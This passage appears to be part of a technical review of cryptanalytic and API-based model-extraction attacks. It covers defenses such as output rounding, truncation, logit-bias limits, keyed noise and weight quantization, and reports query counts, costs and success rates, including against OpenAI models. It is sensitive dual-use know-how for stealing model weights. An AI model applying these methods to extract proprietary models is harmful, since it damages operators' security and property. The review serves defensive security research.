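Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested output rounding in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a 2026 MIT course report. The network still calculates in 64-bit arithmetic, but the interface rounds the result to the nearest multiple of 2^(1−N), where N is the number of bits. They trained networks of three designs, each from three random starting points, and ran the original attack's code on all nine. The attack succeeded on eight networks at 64 bits, which leaves the outputs practically unchanged, and on none at 32 bits.

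The average error from rounding to 32 bits was about 10⁻¹⁰ of the average output, which hardly any customer would notice. The paper describes this error as below the noise of 64-bit arithmetic, which is wrong, because 64-bit numbers resolve differences of about one part in 10¹⁶.

Storing the weights in 16 bits left the original attack almost as successful as before, because a network with coarser weights is still a ReLU network with sharp critical points. Rounding the output, by contrast, turns its slopes into staircases, and the original attack changes the input by so little at each step that the rounded output usually stays the same.

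Noman and colleagues then designed an attack that widens each probe until the output has moved through at least 64 stairs, so an error of one stair changes the measured slope by only about 1.5%. The attack also compares the output at the middle of the probe with the average of the two ends, and rejects the probe if they differ too much, because a neuron has probably switched. The attacker collects about 200 changes of slope, groups those that point in the same direction, and takes the median of each group as one neuron's weights. The researchers tested this attack on six networks, each with one hidden layer of 10 or 20 neurons.

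| Bits kept | Rounding step | Average relative error in outputs | Successes, original attack | Successes, wider probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| 18 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻⁶ | not tested | 5 of 6 |
| 16 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 10⁻³ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | 0.125 | a few percent | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

According to these results, an operator has to round to about 16 bits to resist both attacks. That makes the error about 50,000 times larger than at 32 bits, but still only five parts per million.

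The standard of success for the wider probes was loose. Noman and colleagues counted an extraction as useful if the copy's average error was less than half the average size of the outputs. As a fraction of that size, the best copies' errors were around 0.0001 at 32 bits. In repeated runs with different settings, the errors were between 0.02 and 0.30 at 18 bits and never below 0.6 at 16 bits. The measure also compares outputs instead of weights, and the attack's last step fits the output layer to the network's answers, so a copy can score fairly well even if some of its first-layer weights are wrong.

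Rounding also increased the number of queries needed for extraction. On a network with about 3,300 parameters, the wider-probe attack used 7.7 million queries at 32 bits and 12.2 million at 18 bits, or about 2,300 and 3,700 per parameter. The 2020 attack used about 30 per parameter on the digit classifier. The copies of the smaller network were also much less accurate than the 2020 attack's copy, with errors of 0.12 and 0.35. These comparisons are rough because the networks differ.

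A preliminary test on a deeper network casts doubt on the 16-bit threshold. Noman and colleagues extended the wider-probe attack to a network with two hidden layers of 15 neurons. The copy's error was 0.117 at 32 bits, 0.122 at 16 bits and 0.114 at 8 bits, and the attack failed only at 4 bits. This contradicts their advice that rounding to 8 bits is safe. The network was trained from only one starting point, but the error hardly changed between 32 and 8 bits, which suggests that something other than rounding was limiting the attack.

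They attribute the failures at 16 bits to a wide enough probe no longer fitting between critical points. But if the output rises by 1 per unit of input, 64 rounding steps span an input distance of only 0.002 at 16 bits, compared with 0.5 at 8 bits. The inputs in these tests vary by about 1, so a distance of 0.002 should usually fit between critical points. The threshold may therefore be a limit of this attack, and a better attack might overcome it.

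### Calculating in fewer bits

Many models calculate in 32 or 16 bits throughout, which disturbs an attack more than rounding the result of a 64-bit calculation. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately an attacker can recover individual neurons in each format. The networks had 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons, with either random weights or weights trained on handwritten digits.

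The method uses every number in the output. When a neuron switches, the slopes of all the outputs change in proportion to that neuron's weights, so each output gives another measurement of the direction of those weights. At 32 bits, combining these measurements reduced the error in the direction by a factor of 13 to 18 compared with using a single output, and it required no extra queries. An attacker would lose this advantage if the interface returned only one number.

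At 64-bit precision, the recovered directions were practically exact. At 32 bits, 97% to 98% of attempts to isolate a single switching neuron succeeded, and the largest error in a trained neuron's normalized weights and bias was typically about 0.0008. At 16 bits, only 1% to 2% of attempts succeeded, and even when they did, the recovered directions on trained networks were typically about 50 degrees off.

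At 32 bits, wider probes raised the typical error on trained networks from 0.0008 to about 0.05. The attack was supposed to reject any probe that crossed another neuron's critical point, but 44% of the probes it accepted on trained networks had crossed one. At 64 bits, none of 14,400 had. Abad and colleagues check for a crossing by taking a small step at the end of the probe, and low precision makes such small-step measurements unreliable. The MIT attack compares outputs across the whole probe. An attacker who widens the probes therefore also needs a test for crossings that works at the same precision.

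### One block of a vision transformer

The test closest to a modern language model is the curvature attack by Hasan and Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It measures how the output of a smooth feed-forward block curves, so it needs no critical points.

The experiments used small vision transformers trained to sort 32-by-32-pixel images into ten classes. Each model had four transformer blocks, with activation vectors of 64 numbers and 128 neurons in each feed-forward block. The models classified 78% to 80% of test images correctly. In the main experiments, the attacker sent chosen vectors directly into the last feed-forward block and read the 64 numbers that came out.

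The attack makes 8,193 queries around a single input, enough to estimate every second derivative of all 64 outputs. The attacker then combines the outputs in 16 random ways, which takes no further queries, and obtains 16 matrices of second derivatives. An optimization program searches for 128 directions that together fit all 16 matrices. These directions should match the rows of the block's first weight matrix. With only four combinations, the program could fit the matrices well but still find the wrong directions.

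Hasan and Vassilev score the result by pairing each recovered direction with a true one and averaging the absolute cosine of the angle between them. A perfect score is 1, while 128 random directions in 64 dimensions would score about 0.3 if paired as favorably as possible. Without a defense, the attack averaged 0.92 on models that use the smooth function GELU and 0.94 on those that use SiLU, a similar function.

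To test the defenses, they used one GELU model that had scored 0.92. They either rounded each output to four decimals or added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001, and varied the probe step.

| Probe step | Alignment with rounding | Alignment with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

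Both defenses reduced the attack to roughly chance level at the original step of 0.01 but had almost no effect at 0.30. Noise stayed effective at larger steps than rounding did, because rounding to four decimals is equivalent to noise of only about 0.00003, and the added noise was 3.5 times larger. Since the effect of noise falls with the square of the step, the attacker needed a step about 1.9 times as large to overcome the added noise as to overcome rounding. The results fit this prediction fairly well, with an alignment of 0.75 for noise at a step of 0.20 and 0.69 for rounding at 0.10.

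The attacker can find a good step without knowing the true weights, because the program computes how well its directions reproduce the measured second derivatives for each step. Under both defenses, the fit was best at a step of 0.30. Trying all five steps takes 40,965 queries, so the defenses multiplied the number of queries by at most five.

The test covered one model, one random seed and one level of each defense. Coarser rounding might still prevent the recovery, and Hasan and Vassilev don't claim that it would fail. The recovery is much less exact than in the 2020 attack. An alignment of 0.92 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees, and the attack finds only the directions of the first matrix's rows, not their lengths, the biases or the second matrix.

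To build a working block, the attacker has to fit these remaining parameters by training on the original block's outputs, which is closer to behavioural copying. Hasan and Vassilev did this for undefended models with 12,000 further queries. They put each finished block into its original classifier, which then gave the same answer as before on 93% of test images for GELU models and 95% for SiLU models.

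### When the interface returns only the class

An operator can also withhold every number and return only the predicted class. Attackers can still extract some networks, because they can make up for the missing output digits by using more digits in their inputs. Suppose a classifier labels one input "dog" and another "cat". The attacker queries the point halfway between them, keeps the half whose ends still have different labels, and repeats. Forty queries locate a point on the decision boundary, where the label changes, to within about a trillionth of the distance between the two original inputs.

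In a ReLU network, the decision boundary consists of flat pieces and bends only where a neuron switches on or off, which happens where the neuron's sum is zero. The attacker follows the boundary in a straight line until it bends, then uses more binary searches to measure the boundary's direction on each side of the bend. These two directions give the set of points where the boundary meets the neuron's switching surface. One such set doesn't determine the surface, but in the first layer two different sets from the same neuron usually do. The neuron's weights are perpendicular to that surface.

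Chen and colleagues published the first attack of this kind in 2024, but its running time grew exponentially. In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented one that they said ran in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of neurons and layers. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue that the attack does not always run in polynomial time, because it can recover a neuron only if it detects the neuron switching.

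Some neurons almost never switch between on and off. An attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, because it contributes nothing to the output, but not one that is always on, because it affects every later layer. If a neuron turns off for only one input in a billion, an attacker who picks inputs at random needs about a billion of them to see it happen.

Ito and colleagues trained networks with 20 layers, most of them 256 neurons wide, on images of digits and clothing. In each layer, they found the neuron least likely to switch on or off, and its probability of switching fell exponentially with depth. When they collected a million bends in the decision boundary, the number belonging to each neuron was proportional to how often it switched. When they tried to recover the tenth layer with one always-on neuron missing from the ninth, collecting more bends reduced the error at first, but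 the improvement leveled off.

This evidence comes from networks of one design, tested with random Gaussian inputs, so the trend may not hold for every deep network. An attacker who chose better starting inputs might see some of these neurons switch sooner, though no input can switch a neuron that is truly always on.

The dispute is also less reassuring for operators than the paper's title might suggest, because Ito and colleagues propose their own method for recovering the always-on neurons through their effect on the next layer. The copy may not have the original weights, but it gives the same answers as long as the neurons that never seemed to switch stay in the same state, which they do for almost every input.

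The attacks assume that the attacker can submit any real-valued input and that the network calculates very precisely. An image service that accepts only 256 brightness levels per pixel would cut the binary search short. Limiting input precision may therefore protect such a service better than removing numbers from its outputs, but none of these experiments tested that.

### A defense that confused the attack's bookkeeping

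TraintoDefend, which Kurian and Aysu presented in 2025, changes how the model is trained rather than altering its outputs. A penalty during training pushes pairs of neurons toward similar weights. Similar neurons were meant to switch together, so that each measured change of slope would mix the weights of several neurons. Kurian and Aysu reported that existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

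Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, looked for the stage at which the attack had failed. They used the true weights of the defense's public models, which classify handwritten digits, to check which neurons switched near each critical point. With step sizes up to about 0.00003, no probe in any of the six networks switched two first-layer neurons at once. With a step size of 0.0001, this happened in one network, in 15 of 301,632 probes. The slope measurements were almost always clean, so the defense wasn't working as its designers intended.

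The attack had failed later, when it sorted the measurements by neuron. It treated two measurements as coming from the same neuron if about ten of their 784 normalized weights agreed. In a network whose neurons resemble one another, measurements from different neurons often agree that much. A single false match joined two groups, and enough of them mixed all the neurons together.

Wu and colleagues replaced the rule with one that compares all the weights at once and also checks the bias. Recovery of the first layer rose from 0% to 100% on all six networks, with relative errors of at most 0.0000002. They did not extract the later layers, but the designers had recommended protecting only the first, since existing attacks have to recover it before they can reach the others.

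### The distance to frontier models

None of these attacks could be run on a commercial language model that accepts only text, because they all require changing the input by tiny amounts, and a customer can only replace one token with another. They also assume that the attacker knows the architecture, which frontier model companies often keep secret.

The type of network and its number format are further obstacles. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) tried to recover weights from simulated measurements of a processor's power use. They write that query attacks on ReLU networks typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and small, simple designs, and so don't apply to the 16-bit image networks in their study. Language models are much larger than those networks, and many use smooth activation functions, which have no critical points.

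The ReLU attacks would therefore fail on a frontier model with or without rounding, so their failure would not be evidence that rounding works. The small experiments also don't show that rounding would be useless if someone overcame the other obstacles. At 3,700 queries per parameter, the rate in the MIT study at 18 bits, a model with 70 billion parameters would take about 260 trillion queries. Even this estimate assumes that the number of queries per parameter stays the same as networks grow. The errors would probably get worse, because mistakes in each recovered layer carry over into the next, and none of these studies tested output rounding on a network with more than two hidden layers.

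To recover a secret model's weights, the curvature attack would need the kind of interface that research platforms offer for open-weight models. For a model with activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, one set of second derivatives would take about 34 million queries. Many current language models use gated feed-forward blocks, which multiply two sets of values together, and Hasan and Vassilev have not yet extended the attack to these.

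## Experiments on the last layer of language models

The last layer is the only part of a large language model that outsiders have recovered from a commercial service. The attacker needs only text prompts and the resulting logits, and doesn't have to adjust numerical inputs or know which nonlinear functions the model uses. Researchers have tested truncation, noise and weight quantization as defenses against this attack on real language models.

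### From logits to weights

In a small example, a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and an activation vector of two numbers, g₁ and g₂. Its last layer has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the logits are g₁, g₂ and g₁ + g₂. An attacker who doesn't know the weights sends two prompts and gets the logits (2, 1, 3) and (0, 4, 4). Every later response is a linear combination of these two. For example, (5, −1, 4) is 2.5 times the first minus 0.875 times the second. The responses all lie in a plane, so the attacker can infer that the hidden dimension is 2.

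The two responses also reveal the last layer's weights, W, up to an unknown linear transformation. Placed side by side as columns, the responses form the matrix W·G, where the columns of G are the activation vectors (2, 1) and (0, 4). The transformation is unknown because the attacker never sees G.

For a real model, Carlini and colleagues factor the matrix of logits, Q = W·H, into U·Σ·Vᵀ. The columns of H are the unknown activation vectors, those of U and V are perpendicular directions, and Σ contains the singular values. If they keep only the h largest singular values, where h is the hidden dimension, then

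U·Σ = Q·V = W·(H·V) = W·G

with G = H·V. Using more than h prompts makes the result more precise.

On the open model Pythia-1.4B, the number of large singular values grew with every prompt but stopped at 2,048, the model's hidden dimension. The attack estimates this dimension by finding the largest ratio between consecutive singular values. On six open models with up to 65 billion parameters, the estimate was correct to within one, except on GPT-2 Small, which has weak directions. The errors in the recovered weights ranged from 0.00003 to 0.0006. Random weights gave errors more than 100 times larger for the Pythia and LLaMA models, but only 33 to 50 times larger for the two GPT-2 models.

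### The attack on OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack five models that it offered on January 1, 2024.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole layer | Error in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimated) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimated) | not attempted |
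| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimated) | not attempted |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. These prices no longer apply, because OpenAI responded by preventing the logit bias from affecting the logprobs it returned.

The last layer holds a small share of a model's weights. In LLaMA 7B it has 131 million, less than 2% of the total, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning them. The logits can also reveal whether a model centers each activation vector around zero just before the last layer, which removes one dimension. When the researchers subtracted the average response from all the others, the logits of ada and babbage lost a dimension, so these models use centering.

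Carlini and colleagues also found a way to send fewer queries. An attacker can use the logit bias to make the model repeat one chosen token, and collect logprobs at every repetition. Each repetition lengthens the text and so acts as a new prompt. A query that produces m tokens gives 4m logits instead of 4, so a limit on queries alone would fail to restrict much of what this attacker collects. The attacker's cost falls much less than the number of queries, because the attacker still pays for every token.

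Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered essentially the same attack. They collected nearly 6,000 complete sets of logprobs from gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Hidden dimensions are usually powers of two, and corrupted responses can only make the dimension look larger, so they guessed the true value was 4,096. About 500 corrupted responses would explain the difference.

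When Finlayson and colleagues repeated a query, OpenAI's interface also gave one of several slightly different answers, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. They easily removed this accidental noise by leaving the two most likely tokens unbiased in every query and using the gap between the tokens' logprobs to tell which version had answered. They estimated that, with four versions, collecting enough responses to recover the layer would cost about $2,700 instead of $500.

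### How a logit bias defeats truncation

Suppose an interface returns only the five largest logprobs. The most likely next token is "Paris", with a logprob of −0.1, and an attacker wants the logprob of "helix", which is far down the list. The attacker adds 30 to the logits of "helix" and three other tokens, which brings all four into the top five alongside "Paris". The interface now returns −0.5 for "helix" and −18.5 for "Paris". Since "helix" is 18 ahead after gaining 30, it was originally 12 behind. Its original logprob is therefore −12.1, a probability of about six in a million.

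Each query reveals four new logits this way, so the attack uses 0.25 queries per logit. A complete set of logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues measured the queries per logit and the precision of this attack and five others.

| Logprobs returned | Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 5 | four new tokens and a reference | 0.25 | 23.0 |
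| top 5 | five new tokens, no reference | 0.64 | 11.5 |
| top 1 | lower one token's logit by 1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| none | binary search, one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| none | search on many tokens at once | 5.4 | 15.7 |
| none | the same, with balanced biases | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Reading five new tokens per query should take only 0.2 queries per logit. In practice it took more and gave worse results, because the calculation subtracts nearly equal numbers and loses most of their digits. The top-1 attack needs only 1.0 query per logit, but its 6 bits of precision can distinguish only about 70 levels, while 18 bits can distinguish about 260,000. An attacker who needs precise logits may therefore do better to ignore the single logprob and use only the chosen tokens.

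The best attack without logprobs sets biases for up to 300 tokens in each query. If the model outputs token A, the attacker knows that A's logit plus its bias is at least as large as the same sum for every other token. One response gives hundreds of these inequalities, which narrow the possible range of the logits. The attacker learns most when every token is about equally likely to be output, and adjusting the biases to achieve this reduced the number of queries per logit from 5.4 to 3.7.

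Removing the logprobs entirely multiplied the number of queries the attack needed by about 15 but did not stop it. Truncation protects the last layer only if the operator also limits the logit bias. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method for recovering complete outputs from an interface without a logit bias.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how to recover a token's logprob even when the API prevents the bias from affecting the logprobs, as OpenAI did. The attacker reads the top token's logprob without any bias, then searches for the smallest bias on another token that makes the model choose it. Subtracting this bias from the top token's logprob gives the other token's logprob.

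A successful attack also reduces the number of queries that later ones need. Once an attacker has the last layer, about 4,096 logits from a new prompt are enough to calculate all 100,000, because they determine the activation vector up to the unknown transformation. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that when each query returns the top five logprobs, this reduces the queries needed for a complete output from about 20,000 to 800. One attacker could publish the layer, and others could use it until the operator changed it.

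However, their estimate for an interface without logprobs is too low. They calculate 800,000 queries per output and $16,384 for the whole layer using a base-10 logarithm, but a binary search requires base 2, which gives about 2.7 million queries per output and $54,000 for the layer. The faster search by Carlini and colleagues would take about 370,000 queries per output, though with less precision than this estimate assumes.

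### Lists of banned tokens

Some customers use the logit bias only to keep a model from producing certain words. Carlini and colleagues suggested letting these customers submit a list of banned tokens instead, and wrote that this would prevent the attack. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker could still recover the complete ranking of the tokens, though not their probabilities, by repeatedly asking for the most likely token and banning it until the vocabulary runs out.

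A rough version of the attack needs only a ranking of the tokens. Finlayson and colleagues replaced each token's logit with its rank, subtracted the average rank, and computed the singular values as before. This works because tokens whose logits rise and fall together also move up and down the ranking together. On Pythia-70M, the singular values still dropped at the hidden dimension, and the recovered layer approximated the real one. More rankings improved the approximation, but the error shrank so slowly that the researchers expect an accurate copy to require an exponential number of samples.

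Truncation works well against this attack. The researchers compared the recovered layer with the last layer of a sister model trained on nearly the same data. The attacker had to see roughly the top 16,000 of 50,304 tokens before the recovered layer was closer to the original than the sister model's was. They propose returning no more tokens than the hidden dimension, which is 512 for this model. (An operator who set the limit at exactly that number would reveal it.)

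Limiting the length of the ban list has the same effect as truncation. If users can ban at most 300 tokens, which was OpenAI's limit for the logit bias, an attacker sees only the 301 highest-ranked tokens. A short ban list therefore looks safe against the known attack. With an unlimited list, collecting 65,536 complete rankings, the largest number in the tests, would take about 3.3 billion queries.

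### When rounding helps the attacker

A logit bias reveals only differences between logits, so an attacker should not be able to detect the same number added to every logit. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that the model's own rounding can reveal this number too. A 32-bit floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so the gap between neighboring values doubles at each power of two, for example from about 0.0000019 just below 32 to about 0.0000038 just above it.

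In one example, two tokens have the logits 30 and 28. The attacker adds 2 to the first and about 4.0000014 to the second. The exact sums are 32 and 32.0000014, but the computer rounds the second to 32, so the sums tie and the first token is chosen. If both logits were lower by 0.125, the sums would fall below 32, where the computer can represent more closely spaced numbers. The second sum would then round up to a value above the first, so the second token would be chosen. The chosen token therefore shows whether the logits were 30 and 28 or 29.875 and 27.875, although both pairs give identical probabilities.

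If the range of the logits is known, the method recovers two of them exactly in at most 52 queries. It worked for all 128 test prompts on each of three widely used programs for running language models. Chen and Gong also recovered the complete last layer of a small model, with 512 tokens and a hidden dimension of 64, using only the chosen tokens. The errors were around 0.000001 or less.

The additional information is only one number per prompt, and attackers could already recover almost everything else about the layer. The operator can easily remove the common number by subtracting the largest logit from all of them before adding the bias. In tests, this removed every difference the attack relied on and did not change which tokens the model chose.

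### Coarser weights and a false width

Weight quantization did not protect the hidden dimension of LLaMA 7B. Carlini and colleagues recovered the same value with the same number of queries whether the weights were stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Rounding the entries of W changes the matrix slightly but leaves it with 4,096 columns, so the logits still lie in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The errors from low-precision arithmetic were too small to hide the drop in the singular values.

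An operator can instead make the model look wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues added 256 columns to the last layer of GPT-2 Small, perpendicular to the original ones, and appended 256 random numbers to every activation vector. They made the new columns small enough to have little effect on the model's predictions but large enough to look real. The singular values then dropped at 1,024 instead of near 768.

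They did not test this decoy against an adaptive attacker. If the random numbers change with every query, anyone who can see complete logits can easily detect the decoy. The attacker sends the same prompt twice and subtracts one response from the other. The real activations cancel, leaving a combination of the false columns. A few hundred such differences reveal all 256 false dimensions, which the attacker can then remove. Noise that stays the same whenever a prompt is repeated would prevent this. Even then, the attacker would recover a space containing both the real last layer and the false columns, so the decoy hides the model's size better than its weights.

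### Noise in the logits

Carlini and colleagues also added repeatable noise to logits they had already recovered from GPT-2, ada and babbage, and then recalculated the last layer. The error in the weights rose with the noise. They called the experiment preliminary and did not measure how much worse the models became for users.

Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, tested the effect of noise on an artificial model with a hidden dimension of 64 and logits of about unit size. Increasing the noise from 0.0001 to 1 raised the error in the recovered weights almost in proportion, from 0.000003 to 0.036. The attack found the correct hidden dimension at every noise level. Noise can therefore make the recovered weights much less accurate without hiding the dimension, at least in a small model without weak directions.

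In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues tried to conceal the model's hidden dimension, which an attacker needs to recover the last layer. Most of their experiments used Mistral-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096. They gave the attacker complete logits, as if truncation had failed.

Several kinds of noise failed as defenses. Adding a fixed vector to every response leaves the rank practically unchanged, and so does multiplying each response by a random factor, even though factors between 1 and 11 badly damaged the model's output. Independent noise worked until the attacker repeated each prompt about 40 times and averaged the responses.

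The failure of sorted noise was more surprising. Boyle and colleagues drew Gaussian numbers and arranged them in the same order as the logits, so that adding them would never change the ranking of the tokens. Yet they could recover the hidden dimension from the singular values of the noise alone. As the ranking attack on Pythia-70M showed, the order of the tokens carries much of the same information as the logits, and sorting copies that order into the noise.

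The paper's own defense is the repeatable noise calculated from a secret key and the final activation vector. One version adds a fixed amount to a random half of the tokens. When that amount was 0.1, the drop at 4,096 was still sharp. At 0.5 the curve only bent, and at 1 and 2 nothing was visible.

This protection made the model worse. The table gives its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and the perplexity of its generated text, which is lower when a larger model predicts that text better. KL divergence measures how much the protection changed the model's probabilities, and zero means no change. The last column gives the agreement between the 50 most likely tokens before and after protection.

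| Defense on Mistral-7B | MMLU (%) | Perplexity | KL divergence | Top-50 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 57.78 | 3.40 | 0 | 100% |
| Gaussian noise on a quarter of tokens | 55.28 | 3.58 | 0.12 | 85% |
| Gaussian noise on half | 53.65 | 3.74 | 0.22 | 76% |
| 1 added to a quarter | 54.61 | 3.73 | 0.09 | 81% |
| 2 added to half | 49.28 | 4.49 | 0.38 | 66% |
| 3 added to a tenth | 44.75 | 6.43 | 0.59 | 51% |
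| softplus, then Gaussian noise on a quarter | 56.55 | 3.37 | 3.27 | 94% |

The mildest additive noise lowered MMLU scores by 2.5 points and the strongest by 13. GPT-2's performance dropped more, with perplexity rising from 19.3 to 31.6 when Gaussian noise was applied to a quarter of the tokens.

An operator might add noise only to the reported logprobs, which leaves the generated text as good as before. But if users can set a logit bias, an attacker can ignore the logprobs and work out the noise-free logits from the tokens the model outputs.

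### The softplus variant

The defense in the last row first multiplies all logits by a random factor between 1 and 4, which changes from prompt to prompt. It then applies the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), which hardly changes large positive numbers and squeezes negative ones toward zero. Finally, it adds the keyed noise. The first two steps keep the tokens in the same order and usually widen the gaps between the highest logits, so the noise seldom changes which token ranks first.

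Softplus keeps the order of the tokens but changes their probabilities. For example, three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With a factor of 2.5 and no noise, softplus changes the logits to 5.0, 2.6 and 0.7 and the probabilities to 0.91, 0.08 and 0.01. On Mistral-7B, the KL divergence was 3.22 without noise and 3.27 with it, so the noise added little. The total variation distance was 0.50, meaning the defense moved half of the probability from some tokens to others.

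The quality tests could hardly detect this. MMLU scores depend only on which answer the model rates most probable. For the perplexity test, Boyle and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.1, where the model nearly always picks its top token. A customer who samples at an ordinary temperature would get noticeably different text, and anyone who uses the logprobs to measure confidence would be badly misled. The score of 56.55 therefore understates how much this defense degrades the model's output.

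Softplus without noise gives no protection, since an attacker can invert the function. Boyle and colleagues also defeated versions that add or subtract a fixed amount after the softplus. When the operator subtracts 1 from some tokens, the attacker can find the amount from the most negative value in the response and add it back. When the operator adds 1, a similar correction gave an estimate of about 3,600 for the hidden dimension, close enough to be useful. None of their attacks succeeded against the version with Gaussian noise, which has no single amount to undo.

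A gap remains even there, because the Gaussian noise in the table affects only a quarter of the tokens. The rest have clean softplus values, which an attacker can invert exactly if the interface returns enough digits. This would give the attacker a low-rank matrix with large errors in up to a quarter of its entries. Boyle and colleagues tried the method for separating low-rank matrices from sparse errors against additive noise, and it did no better than ordinary singular values. A quarter may be too many errors for the method, since its inventors demonstrated success with up to 10%. Still, combining it with softplus inversion is an obvious next attack that the defense needs to survive.

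### Would more prompts break the noise?

In the main Mistral-7B tests, the attacker had 10,000 prompts, each a random pair of tokens. That is about 2.4 times the hidden dimension, which is more than enough if the logits are clean but too few if they are noisy.

The random-matrix threshold for additive noise implies that doubling the noise multiplies the number of prompts the attacker needs by 16. Since 10,000 prompts left the dimension just visible at a noise level of 0.5, about 160,000 should reveal it at 1, and about 2.6 million at 2. No one has tested this extrapolation. The attacker would have enough prompts, because 32,000 tokens form about a billion two-token prompts, but might not be able to make enough queries. An attacker limited to the top five logprobs needs 8,000 queries per prompt, or about 20 billion for 2.6 million prompts.

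Boyle and colleagues ran one larger test, but its attack used the data poorly. They collected responses to 50 sets of 10,000 different prompts and averaged the 50 matrices. Averaging shrank the variation in the activations along with the noise, and the attack did not reveal the dimension. Putting all 500,000 responses into one large matrix would have revealed directions about 2.7 times weaker. By the extrapolation above, that would defeat an added amount of 1, though not the 2 used here. They leave the breaking point of keyed noise to future work.

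Keyed noise also requires the model to compute exactly the same activations each time it receives the same prompt. A good keyed function gives completely different noise if even the last digit of the activation vector changes. If an interface returns one of four slightly different answers to the same prompt, as OpenAI's seems to have done in 2024, each answer would have different noise. An attacker could average the four, which would halve the noise and reduce the number of prompts needed by a factor of 16. The operator can avoid this by calculating the noise from the complete text of the prompt, which Boyle and colleagues mention as an alternative.

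### What the attacker still lacks

The attacks so far recover the last layer up to an unknown linear transformation. Carlini and colleagues described a way to narrow this down to a rotation. Most language models rescale each activation vector to a fixed length before the last layer, so the vectors lie on a sphere. The last layer stretches this sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse, whose shape reveals how much the layer stretches each direction. Rotating the sphere leaves it unchanged, so no set of logits can reveal the rotation.

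Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) calculated the cost of this extra step in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. An ellipse in d dimensions has about d²/2 unknown numbers, so the attacker needs about that many complete outputs instead of about d. Each output takes a number of queries proportional to d, so the total number of queries grows at least as fast as d³. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, they estimated a cost of $1,056 for babbage-002 and about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. The second figure assumes a hidden dimension of 4,650, and would be closer to $103,000 if the true value is 4,096. For a hypothetical model with a hidden dimension of 8,192, priced like GPT-4 Turbo, they estimated over $16 million.

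Computing time is a larger obstacle than the bill. Fitting the ellipse takes time proportional to d⁶, so doubling the hidden dimension makes it 64 times longer. The method worked well on a model with one million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64. Finlayson and colleagues extrapolate that a model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years on their 64 processors. They propose using the ellipse as a signature, because its owner can easily check whether logprobs lie on it and an outsider can't produce new ones that do. The signature's security depends on known methods being slow, so a faster algorithm would weaken it.

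The layers below the last one are harder to recover. Khilar argues that some of their weights are impossible to recover because they never affect the output. In an artificial example, the inputs to a layer varied in only 8 of 64 directions, so 1,792 of the 2,048 degrees of freedom in the layer's first weight matrix had no effect on any response. Inputs in real models probably vary in more directions, which would make this share smaller. An attacker who wants only a working copy doesn't need the weights that have no effect, but would still have to find the rest. No one has extended the last-layer attack to do so.

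Low rank also helps in copying a model's behavior. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) studies large tables of logits whose rows represent beginnings of texts and whose columns cover possible continuations. For real language models, these tables are close to low-rank. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) prove that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with this property by requesting logits for texts of its choice. The algorithm produces a model that generates similar text, but it never computes the original weights, so hiding the hidden dimension alone would not stop it.

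## Experiments with prediction poisoning and trained copies

An attacker who only wants a model that behaves like the original can train a copy on the original's responses instead of solving equations for its weights. Small random errors in the responses have little effect on the copy, because training averages over thousands of them. In prediction poisoning, the defender tries to choose errors that don't average out.

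### Turning the gradient

The attacker trains the copy by gradient descent, computing for each input a direction in which to move the copy's weights. This direction is a weighted sum over the classes. Each class contributes the direction that would raise the copy's probability for that class, weighted by the probability the original returned for it. If y is the list of returned probabilities, and row k of a matrix G is the gradient of the logarithm of the copy's probability for class k, the sum is Gᵀy.

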